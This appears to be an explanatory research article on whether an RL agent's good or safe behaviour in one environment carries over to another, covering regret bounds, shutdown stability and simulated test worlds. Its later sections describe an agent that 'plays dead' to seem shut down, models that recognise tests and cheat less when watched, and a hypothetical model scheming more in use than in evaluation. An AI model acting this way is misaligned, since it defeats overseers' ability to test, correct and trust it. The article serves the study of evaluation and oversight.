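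Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the coin is on the left in 2% of training episodes and in 90% of episodes after deployment. The policy "always go right" would then have an average return of 0.98 in training and 0.1 after deployment. Training that only gets within 0.05 of the best average could produce this policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with minimax regret training, which looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

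$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big( V^*(\theta) - V^\pi(\theta) \big),$$

where $V^*(\theta)$ is the best possible return in level $\theta$ and $V^\pi(\theta)$ is the return of policy $\pi$. An adversary chooses the level. However rare left-hand coins are, the adversary can choose one and expose "always go right".

They prove that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under any mix of the same levels. An agent that can see which level it is in could follow the best policy for each, so the minimum is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so in every mix.

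The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. An agent in the middle that can't see the coin averages at most 0.905, as calculated earlier. If it tries a random end first, its regret is 0.095 wherever the coin is. The bound then becomes $\varepsilon + 0.095$.

In practice, the adversary has to find revealing levels and estimate regret in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in one corner, in the second the cheese was usually on a dish, and the third used keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

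With a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest mazes, or about 1% in the dish mazes. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so a percentage that is enough for one task may not be enough for another.

One kind of adversary stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and replayed them. The other, ACCEL, also made small random changes to stored levels. In the corner mazes, every method based on regret worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL used the exact regret, which an algorithm calculated by solving each maze, it worked in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested.

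An exact solution is rarely available, so the researchers also used the highest return achieved in a level as an estimate of the best possible return. In the chest mazes, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates gave the adversary inaccurate information about which levels had high regret.

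The adversary also can't replay levels that never occur. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to levels could create them. In the corridor, an adversary limited to M can't find a distinguishing level, because M contains no left-hand coin. Even when the adversary finds such levels, the method relies on their rewards being correct. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded reaching the right-hand end in levels with a left-hand coin, minimax regret training would reinforce the mistake.

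### When seeing the whole level isn't enough

An agent that can see the whole level may still not know what the level implies. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. After training in a limited number of zoos, the robot can read their maps perfectly, so relying on the map is the best policy in training. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better.

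Each zoo is fully observed, since the map gives the otters' location. But from the robot's point of view, several ways of reading maps fit its training data, and it doesn't know which is correct. Ghosh and colleagues express this as an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, chance selects an environment $E$ from all those consistent with the training data $D$, in proportion to their probability given $D$. The agent sees its state in $E$ but not which environment was selected. If the initial probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in deployment is

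$$J(\pi) = \sum_E P(E \mid D)\, J_E(\pi),$$

where $J_E(\pi)$ is its return in environment $E$. (For a continuous range of environments, an integral replaces the sum.)

To see the effect on a policy, suppose a picture on the corridor wall shows which end has the coin, and the agent has learned to read such pictures from a small training set. It starts in the middle and sees an unfamiliar picture, which it reads correctly with probability 0.9. If it walks to the end it has chosen and stays there, its expected return is 0.9. If it walks to the other end when the first is empty, its expected return is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.981$.

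In training, where the agent reads every picture correctly, both policies go straight to the coin and earn 1. Both have a perfect trajectory match with "always go right" in M, so the training runs don't show which one the agent has learned. Turning back also requires memory, because the agent passes through the middle again and sees the same picture there.

Standard algorithms give an agent no incentive to learn this kind of recovery, since an optimal policy for a fully observed MDP needs neither memory nor randomness. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to label pictures of clothing, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and unlimited guesses per picture. On new pictures, it either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong label forever. Two altered versions did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other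 eliminated labels one by one.

An agent without memory does best in this game by guessing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right. If two labels have a 90% and a 10% chance, it should guess them 75% and 25% of the time. It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.1 for an agent that remembers its mistake. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes a similar failure in mazes, where an agent that runs into a wall keeps running into it.

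These examples weaken the case for judging an agent by how well it matches the best policy in each training level. The robot that looks through windows doesn't match the best policy in any training zoo, yet it may do better in new zoos than one that does. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for deployment can take actions that are suboptimal in every environment consistent with the data. This problem doesn't arise if one policy is optimal in all of those environments. An exact map can supply such a policy, as the reflection map does with "go to the coin", but the agent still has to learn to apply the map correctly in levels it hasn't seen.

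Ghosh and colleagues also tested a remedy called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of four video games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with 50 training levels, PPO got worse on new levels as training continued, until it scored below the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies are only a rough approximation of all the environments that fit the data, so these results support the general approach more than this particular algorithm.

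### Generalising to larger tasks

Some results allow conclusions about tasks an agent hasn't encountered. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, consider training and test tasks that differ only in where the agent starts. In the test task, the agent may start so far from the goal that it visits none of the states it saw in training. Their agent doesn't observe the full state, so the map $f$ merges histories of observations and actions. The agent then follows the policy that is best in the merged training task.

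Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the test task, $\pi_f$ the agent's policy, and $J$ the expected return in the test task. Mustakim and Lehnert prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) \le \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} \sum_d \Big( e_r + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} V_{\max}\, e_p + e'_r + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} V_{\max}\, e'_p \Big).$$

The errors $e_r$ and $e_p$ measure how much the rewards and transition probabilities of the test task differ from those of its merged version. The errors $e'_r$ and $e'_p$ measure the same differences between the merged training task and the merged test task. Each error is an average weighted by how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. The sum includes one set of errors weighted by the visits of $\pi^*$ and another weighted by the visits of $\pi_f$. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return.

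Weighting by visits can make the bound much tighter than one based on the worst state. In the variant lamp corridor, suppose the agent starts in cell 1 in both tasks and we merge the lit and dark versions of each cell. The training and test tasks are the same, so $e'_r$ and $e'_p$ are 0. Every move to the right in the merged task succeeds with probability 0.95, which differs from the true probability by 0.05 whether the lamp is lit or dark. With $V_{\max} = 1$, the bound is about 0.27, compared with about 10 from the bisimulation metric. Mustakim and Lehnert use a more cautious $V_{\max}$, the largest reward divided by $1 - \gamma$, which gives 1.9 here.

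The drawback is that the weights depend on the two policies. If a policy never goes near the reward, errors near the reward get no weight, so a map can have a small error even if it is wrong there. The analyst therefore needs to know, or at least estimate, where the best policy goes in the test task.

The theorem also helps to locate the failure in the coin corridor. Suppose the coin is on the right in training and on the left in the test:

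- If the map keeps the coin's side, the test puts the agent in merged states that it never visited in training, so it has learned nothing about them.
- If the map drops the coin, the agent knows every merged state, but moving right from cell 2 earned 1 in training and earns 0 in the test.
- If the map reflects the corridor and the actions are "towards the reward" and "away from the reward", all four errors are 0 and the policy carries over without loss.

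Two further errors can occur even when the task stays the same. A map can merge histories that need different actions, and a short training run can leave the agent with poor estimates for some merged states. A finer map reduces the first problem but makes the agent more likely to encounter unfamiliar merged states. Mustakim and Lehnert therefore expect an intermediate number of merged states to work best, although their formula assumes that visits are spread randomly over the merged states.

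The researchers illustrate the trade-off with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". The agent moves on an infinite grid, and after each move it learns only whether it has got closer to the goal. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in the main test. The map keeps the last $k$ moves and observations and discards the rest. For each resulting history, the researchers work out how often each move was best in training, and the agent chooses its moves with those frequencies. If it meets a history that never occurred in training, it moves at random.

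Keeping four steps of history gave the fewest mistakes. With one or two steps, the agent often had too little information to choose a direction. With more than four, it met more and more histories that weren't in its table. When tests started further away, the four-step agent made more mistakes in total, but not more relative to the distance.

This is good evidence that a policy from a small task can work in a much larger one. But the researchers chose the map by hand and calculated the policy by listing every history that could occur in training. They leave open how an agent could learn such a map. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable policy exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find it.

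### What a policy reveals about its environment

If an agent can pursue many different goals, an analyst can find out more from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as an instruction, such as "reach cell 3, then return to cell 1". A goal has depth $n$ if it consists of $n$ subgoals in sequence. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that an analyst can then use the agent's choices to estimate every transition probability $p$ of its environment, with an error of at most

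$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method gives the agent a choice between two predictions. Suppose that, in the variant lamp corridor for an agent without a lamp sensor, the agent returns to cell 1 after each reward so that it can try again. The analyst asks it to try to move right from cell 1 a hundred times. It succeeds if it first moves left and then at most $k$ attempts work, or if it first moves right and then more than $k$ attempts work. The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A perfect agent switches from right to left when $k$ is about 95, so the estimated probability that a move right from cell 1 works is about 0.95.

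For this probability, with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.03. If both agents can follow a wide range of goals, the analyst can therefore also compare them by estimating the two sets of transition probabilities from their behaviour and checking whether the map preserves them. In M, a move to the right from cell 1 succeeds with probability 1. With $\delta = 0.1$, the analyst can detect the difference from 0.95 only if the agent in N can handle goals of depth 44 or more.

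Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't meet the conditions of the theorem. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The original theorem also requires a deterministic agent that observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. For agents that randomize their actions, $\delta$ has to be below 0.5 and the bound is looser, rising from about 0.03 to 0.07 in the example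 above. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how the agent behaves in a changed environment. The theorem shows that the transition probabilities can be reconstructed from the agent's policy, but it doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. If two variables always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which affects the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when someone fixes one of them, as in the treatment example. The estimates also don't show which goal the agent would pursue without an instruction, since an agent that knows exactly how to reach either end of the coin corridor might still always go right.

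A policy for a single goal reveals much less about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and assume that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely. They prove that learning the optimal deterministic policy for a known reward then provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

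The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state also swaps those actions in the optimal policy. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Three states and two actions give eight policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible environments to one eighth, which is 3 bits of information. Describing the environment completely takes 12 independent probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits, while a complete description takes 1,900 probabilities.

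This result holds for any reward that varies between states, and for discounted, total or average reward. It assumes that the policy is exactly optimal and that the analyst doesn't favour one labelling of the actions over another. Two agents with the same optimal policy for one goal may therefore come from very different environments, and a match between them is weak evidence that they would agree on a second goal.

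### Which evidence supports which claim

The table pairs each kind of evidence with the most an analyst can conclude from it.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An exact map from N to M | N has a policy that matches M's and earns the same | Training may select another policy |
| A match in ordinary training runs | The agent will behave similarly in episodes like those | States that training rarely or never reaches |
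| A match in states where rival policies differ | The agent doesn't follow those rivals there | Rivals that nobody thought of |
| An exact map and a match in every state it covers | The agent earns what M's policy earns, from any covered start | Changes to the environment itself |
| Low regret in every level of a known set | Low regret under any mix of those levels | Levels outside the set |
| A small error in Mustakim and Lehnert's bound | The policy of the merged training task works in the test task | The agent may not have learned that map or policy |
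| Preferences of many agents with similar training | A statistical prediction for a new agent | Other networks, tasks and algorithms |
| Low regret over many deep goals | The policy encodes the environment's transition probabilities | Which goal the agent pursues without instructions |

For most trained agents, the most practical way to strengthen a claim about an agent's behavior is to test it in the states where the candidate policies differ. In the coin corridor, a deterministic agent that has passed training needs only two more tests, both with the coin on the left. The agent starts in the middle in one test and in cell 3 in the other. Together, the two tests distinguish all four policies that are optimal in training.

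In a game such as CoinRun, no small set of levels covers every case, so the analyst has to sample. If an agent reaches the coin in all of 299 randomly chosen test levels, its failure rate on levels drawn in the same way is below 1% with 95% confidence. The coin in the test levels should be somewhere an agent that just runs right wouldn't touch it, since otherwise an agent that ignores the coin could pass many of them.

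## Whether safe behaviour in a simple test world carries over

Developers often test an agent in a simulated world to find out whether it will do anything harmful. In that case, M is the simulation and N is the world where people will use the agent. A small bound on regret would show that the agent loses little reward in moving from M to N, but not that it is safe.

### Why a bound on regret doesn't limit rare harm

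Suppose a vase stands between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor, and the agent starts in cell 2. It has a third action, rush, which takes it to cell 3 as going right does, but breaks the vase one time in a thousand. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so "always rush" has a regret of 0, the same as "always go right", and no bound on regret can distinguish the two policies. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent that rushes is almost certain to break at least one vase. In the terms of *Position* (2026), a score does not identify a property if two policies can have the same score but differ in the property.

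Even if a broken vase cancels the reward of 1, "always rush" has a regret of only 0.001. In general, if the harm reduces the reward by $L$ and brings no gain elsewhere, a regret of at most $R$ means the probability of harm is at most $R/L$. With $L = 1$, guaranteeing a probability below one in a million requires a regret bound below one in a million, but the bisimulation metric gave a bound of about 10 for the variant lamp corridor. Raising $L$ doesn't easily solve this. If the breakage probability in M is slightly off, a larger $L$ also magnifies the resulting error in expected reward, so $R$ grows along with $L$.

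The alternative is to measure harm separately. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines two functions for each policy, its value and its probability of ending in a failure state. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how to calculate such a probability with standard methods. It adds one bit to the state, which records whether the agent has already entered the unsafe region, and assigns a cost of 1 on the first entry only. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever entering that region. A map that preserves this probability can't merge a state where the vase is whole with one where it is broken.

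This calculation doesn't discount later costs. With discounting, the total is lower than the probability and approaches it only as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, as *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) notes. Bounds that divide by $1 - \gamma$ are useless in that limit, so it is better to fix the number of steps. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) does this for a process simplified by merging states into groups. If a policy stays safe for $T$ steps with probability at least $\alpha$ in the merged process, it stays safe in the original with probability at least $\alpha - TK$, where $K$ is the error that merging adds at each step. With $\alpha = 0.999$, 100 steps and an error of 0.00001 per step, the guarantee is 0.998, so the risk that the tester has to allow for doubles from 0.001 to 0.002.

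### Does an agent that accepts shutdown keep accepting it?

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one MDP also won't resist it in a similar one. They chose shutdown because a power-seeking agent has a reason to avoid it, since it can't act once it is off. An agent that seeks power in other ways but lets people switch it off can probably do only limited damage.

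In the model, some states are safe, and an agent that enters a safe state can never leave. The analyst decides which states count as safe, which might be those where the agent has switched itself off or handed control to people for the rest of the run. The analyst can also add conditions, such as requiring the agent to shut down within five minutes.

Gunter and colleagues first consider agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. They call a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if its regret is below $\varepsilon$ in every state. An MDP is $(k, \varepsilon)$-safe if every $\varepsilon$-optimal policy reaches a safe state within $k$ steps on average, wherever it starts. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know which $\varepsilon$-optimal policy the agent has learned.

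Suppose cell 3 is the safe state in the three-cell corridor M. A policy with regret below 0.1 in every cell may be slightly delayed, but it still reaches cell 3 in at most about 3.3 moves on average, so M is (4, 0.1)-safe.

To compare two MDPs, they use the bisimulation distance between states, scaled so that the weights on immediate rewards and on later differences add up to 1. The distance between the MDPs is the largest distance from any state of either one to its nearest counterpart in the other. Their theorem assumes that M and N have the same actions and discount factor and that M is $(k, \varepsilon)$-safe. There is then some $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which depends on M, such that N is $(k + 1, \varepsilon/2)$-safe if it meets two conditions:

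1. The distance between M and N is less than $\delta$.
2. Every state of N that isn't safe is more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ away from every safe state.

The proof turns a nearly optimal policy for N into one for M, which works because the values in the two processes are close. It then shows that the two policies move between states with nearly the same probabilities. This step needs the gap of $\sqrt{\delta}$, because a small transport distance implies that little probability is misplaced only if the states are some distance apart. If the probabilities are close enough, the average time to shutdown changes by less than one step.

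The variant lamp corridor, where a lit lamp makes one in ten moves to the right fail, is too far from M for the theorem to apply. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, its distance from M is 0.05, so $\delta$ must be above 0.05. But one of its unsafe states is only 0.09 from cell 3, so $\delta$ must also be below about 0.008. Both conditions can hold only if moves under a lit lamp fail less than about 1.3% of the time, and the theorem may require an even smaller $\delta$. Yet an agent that always goes right in this corridor reaches cell 3 in at most 2.2 moves on average. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorem allows may be too small to be useful.

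### Playing dead

The theorem is false without the condition on the gap. Gunter and colleagues show this with an agent that plays dead, whose behaviour they compare to what researchers have seen in simulated organisms.

In the corridor version of the example, moving right from cell 2 still earns 1 but now leads to a sleeping state instead of cell 3. Moving right in the sleeping state does nothing. Moving left earns 0.001 and has a one in a thousand chance of returning the agent to cell 2, where it can earn the 1 again. The sleeping state is about 0.002 away from cell 3, and the modified corridor as a whole is about 0.002 away from M. The best policy in M ends in cell 3 after two moves, but the best policy here never shuts down. It keeps moving left in the sleeping state, wakes after 1,000 steps on average, collects the reward and goes back to sleep.

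Someone who watched the sleeping agent for 100 steps would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing happen. Reducing the chance of waking and the small reward further brings the corridor as close to M as one likes, but under the best policy the agent still wakes.

This construction removes every route to the real cell 3, so no policy can shut down and the agent only chooses whether to wake. The problem remains even if the agent can choose between the two exits from cell 2. The sleeping state has a value of about 0.019 and cell 3 has a value of zero, so the best policy enters the sleeping state and only appears to shut down.

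The definition of safety also has gaps. Suppose someone changes an MDP so that every move has a one-in-a-million chance of switching the agent off. This tiny change limits the average time to shutdown to at most a million steps, whatever the agent does, but few people would call the agent safe for that reason. An agent can also resist shutdown and still meet the definition, as long as it eventually shuts down. The theorem must be applied to the reward the agent actually pursues, which after goal misgeneralization isn't the one its designers chose.

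### Shutdown for a fixed policy

Language models have no known reward for which they are nearly optimal, so for these models Gunter and colleagues fix the policy and ask how its probability of shutting down changes with the environment. A state combines an embedding (the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes from the text so far) with facts about the world that the model can't observe. An action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself.

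They now measure the change from one MDP to another by how far the embeddings move and how much the transition probabilities change:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, |S|\, b \sum_{s} |\Delta s| \; + \sum_{s, a, s'} |\Delta p(s' \mid s, a)|.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $b$ limits how quickly the model's action probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability of reaching a safe state falls by at most $B$ times this distance, where

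$$B = \frac{1}{1 - \lambda} \Big( 1 + \frac{1}{1 - \lambda} \Big)\, |S_{\text{safe}}|.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. It is close to 1 if the agent tends to stay among those states for a long time. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of leaving them at each step and there is one safe state. Then $\lambda = 0.99$ and $B = 10{,}100$. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by no more than 0.01, the total change has to be below one in a million. The total change is the sum of every state's movement multiplied by the number of states, which is enormous for a language model.

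The probability that an agent eventually shuts down can rise suddenly. If the agent would otherwise stay in an unsafe state forever, even a tiny chance of moving to a safe state at each step means that it will eventually shut down.

This version doesn't need a bisimulation metric, and a tester can estimate the probability of shutdown by running the model many times. But it covers only the policy being tested, so any further training requires a new estimate.

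### What a test world can leave out

A different approach is to design the test world so that the agent's experience in it is exactly what it would be in the real one. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) works out how far a designer can simplify a simulation under this requirement, without making assumptions about the agent's policy or abilities.

They define the agent's interface as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. An outcome is whatever reaches the agent, such as an observation and a reward. Two worlds with the same interface are equivalent in Armstrong's sense, so no agent, however capable, can tell them apart.

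A simulation produces an interface by keeping a memory state. At each step it takes in an action, produces an outcome and updates its memory. Storing the complete history always works, but the memory then grows without limit. To save memory, the designer can merge two states $s$ and $t$ if, for every action $a$, outcome $y$ and group of merged states $C$,

$$p(y, C \mid s, a) = p(y, C \mid t, a).$$

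This is a bisimulation that also preserves outcomes, and Rosas and colleagues prove that such a merge leaves the interface unchanged. (Their printed definition of a bisimulation compares outcomes and next groups separately. That isn't enough when the next group depends on the outcome.)

The requirement is stricter than requiring a homomorphism, because it doesn't allow the designer to rename actions or outcomes. Removing the lamp from the original lamp corridor leaves the interface unchanged for an agent without a lamp sensor, but an agent with one would notice that the lamp was gone. The reflection map for the coin corridor also fails the requirement, because left and right look different to the agent.

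The table lists the main ways to simplify a test world.

| Simplification | Agent's possible experience | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Merge states that meet the condition exactly | Unchanged | Events that never reach the agent |
| Merge states that nearly meet it | Changed | The guarantee that no agent can notice |
| Allow negative "probabilities" | Unchanged | States that the tester can simulate and interpret |
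| Track only what the agent could infer from its history | Unchanged | The hidden causes of events, and sometimes memory |

The agent may not observe the harm that the tester is looking for. If the agent can't see or hear the vase break, an exact merge may remove the vase from the simulation. The tester should therefore count the broken vase as an outcome when deciding what to merge.

Negative probabilities arise because merging memory states can't remove every redundancy. Each memory state has a list of probabilities, one for every future sequence of outcomes under every sequence of actions. Two states can be merged only if their lists are identical. But a third state's list may be the average of two others, and the simulation can then drop that state and choose one of the other two at random instead. Sometimes the weights in such a combination have to be negative. The simulation can then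 still calculate correct probabilities for everything the agent observes, using as few states as possible, but it can't generate a history of the world behind those observations, because no event can happen with a negative probability.

The last row of the table describes what Rosas and colleagues call the $\epsilon$-transducer, which merges two histories if they lead to the same predictions. It is the smallest simulation whose state depends only on the past, and it contains everything about the interface that an agent could learn to predict. It isn't always small. Suppose the lamp in the variant corridor stays lit or dark for the whole episode, and the agent has no lamp sensor. An ordinary simulation needs to track only the agent's cell and whether the lamp is lit, but the $\epsilon$-transducer has to track the probability that the lamp is lit, given the agent's experience. Each successful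 move to the right makes a lit lamp slightly less likely, and an agent can walk back and forth between cells 1 and 2 any number of times, so this probability can take infinitely many values.

A tester who has seen something go wrong may want to run the simulation backwards to find the cause. Rosas and colleagues prove that this works only if the present state and the last action determine the probabilities of the previous state. M doesn't meet this condition. An agent in cell 1 whose last action was to move left may have come from cell 2, or may have already been in cell 1 and pushed against the wall, depending on its earlier actions. The tester can still estimate past states from the full record, but the estimates don't always form a simulation with the same interface. Therefore, no single test world is best for every purpose.

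### When the agent can tell a test from real use

Suppose $f$ maps a test situation $t$ and a real situation $u$ to the same state. For a test in $t$ to show what the agent will do in $u$, the policy must act alike in both:

$$f(t) = f(u) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \pi(a \mid t) = \pi(a \mid u) \text{ for every action } a.$$

If the test world has the same interface as the real one, every policy meets this condition, because the agent can't tell the two worlds apart. If the interfaces differ slightly, the probability that the agent does any particular thing differs between the worlds by at most $\tau$, the total variation distance between the distributions of the agent's histories in the two worlds.

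An agent can use up that whole allowance. One example is an agent without a lamp sensor that goes right until a move fails and then goes left forever. In M, where moves never fail, it behaves exactly like an agent that always goes right, however long the test lasts. In the variant lamp corridor, at least one of the two moves from cell 1 to cell 3 fails in 9.75% of episodes, which is also the value of $\tau$. In all of those episodes, the agent turns round and never reaches the reward.

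A test can guarantee much less when a visible cue distinguishes it from real use. Suppose the lamp in the original lamp corridor is lit throughout every test and dark throughout real use. The map that ignores the lamp is still exact, but the agent's policy may depend on the lamp. An agent that goes right when the lamp is lit and left when it is dark earns 0.9 from cell 1 in every test and nothing in real use. Here $\tau = 1$, so the test gives no guarantee about real use.

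Running more tests of the same kind doesn't show whether safe behaviour carries over. In a toy example from *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), two hypothetical systems had nearly identical, very low failure rates when a cue was present, as it was in every test, but the rates diverged sharply once the cue was sometimes absent. Averaging over tests and real use can also hide a difference in behaviour between the two settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy that scores 1 in tests and 0 in use with a policy that scores 0.5 in both. Both average 0.5 over an equal mix of the two settings, so the tester has to estimate the score in each setting separately and subtract. In another of the paper's examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer has promised a rate of at most 10% in use. If being tested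 lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, which makes the promise false even though the test seemed to support it.

Current language models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. All 12 did much better than chance, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on how well models detect tests unprompted, because a direct question may lead a model to use clues it would otherwise ignore.

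A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the guarantee for fixed policies. Gunter and colleagues expect that as models get better at telling tests from real use, the embeddings of the two will move further apart, which increases the distance in their theorem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could already separate test prompts from deployment prompts, though not perfectly, using the internal activity of each of six models.

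The condition still holds if a model recognises a test but behaves the same anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and criticises Anthropic for reporting how often a model recognises tests but saying little about how much this changes its behaviour.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such a change directly. It gave Anthropic's models a task with an opportunity to cheat, with and without an extra line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Claude Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The results are tentative and come from a single, rather obvious cue. Still, the task was otherwise the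 same, so a map between its two versions would normally merge them, which would be a mistake for Fable 5.2 because its cheating rate differed between them.

Testers can repeat this kind of comparison with other cues, changing one at a time and keeping the task fixed. This can reveal whether a model depends on the cues they vary, but the model may also depend on a cue they haven't noticed.
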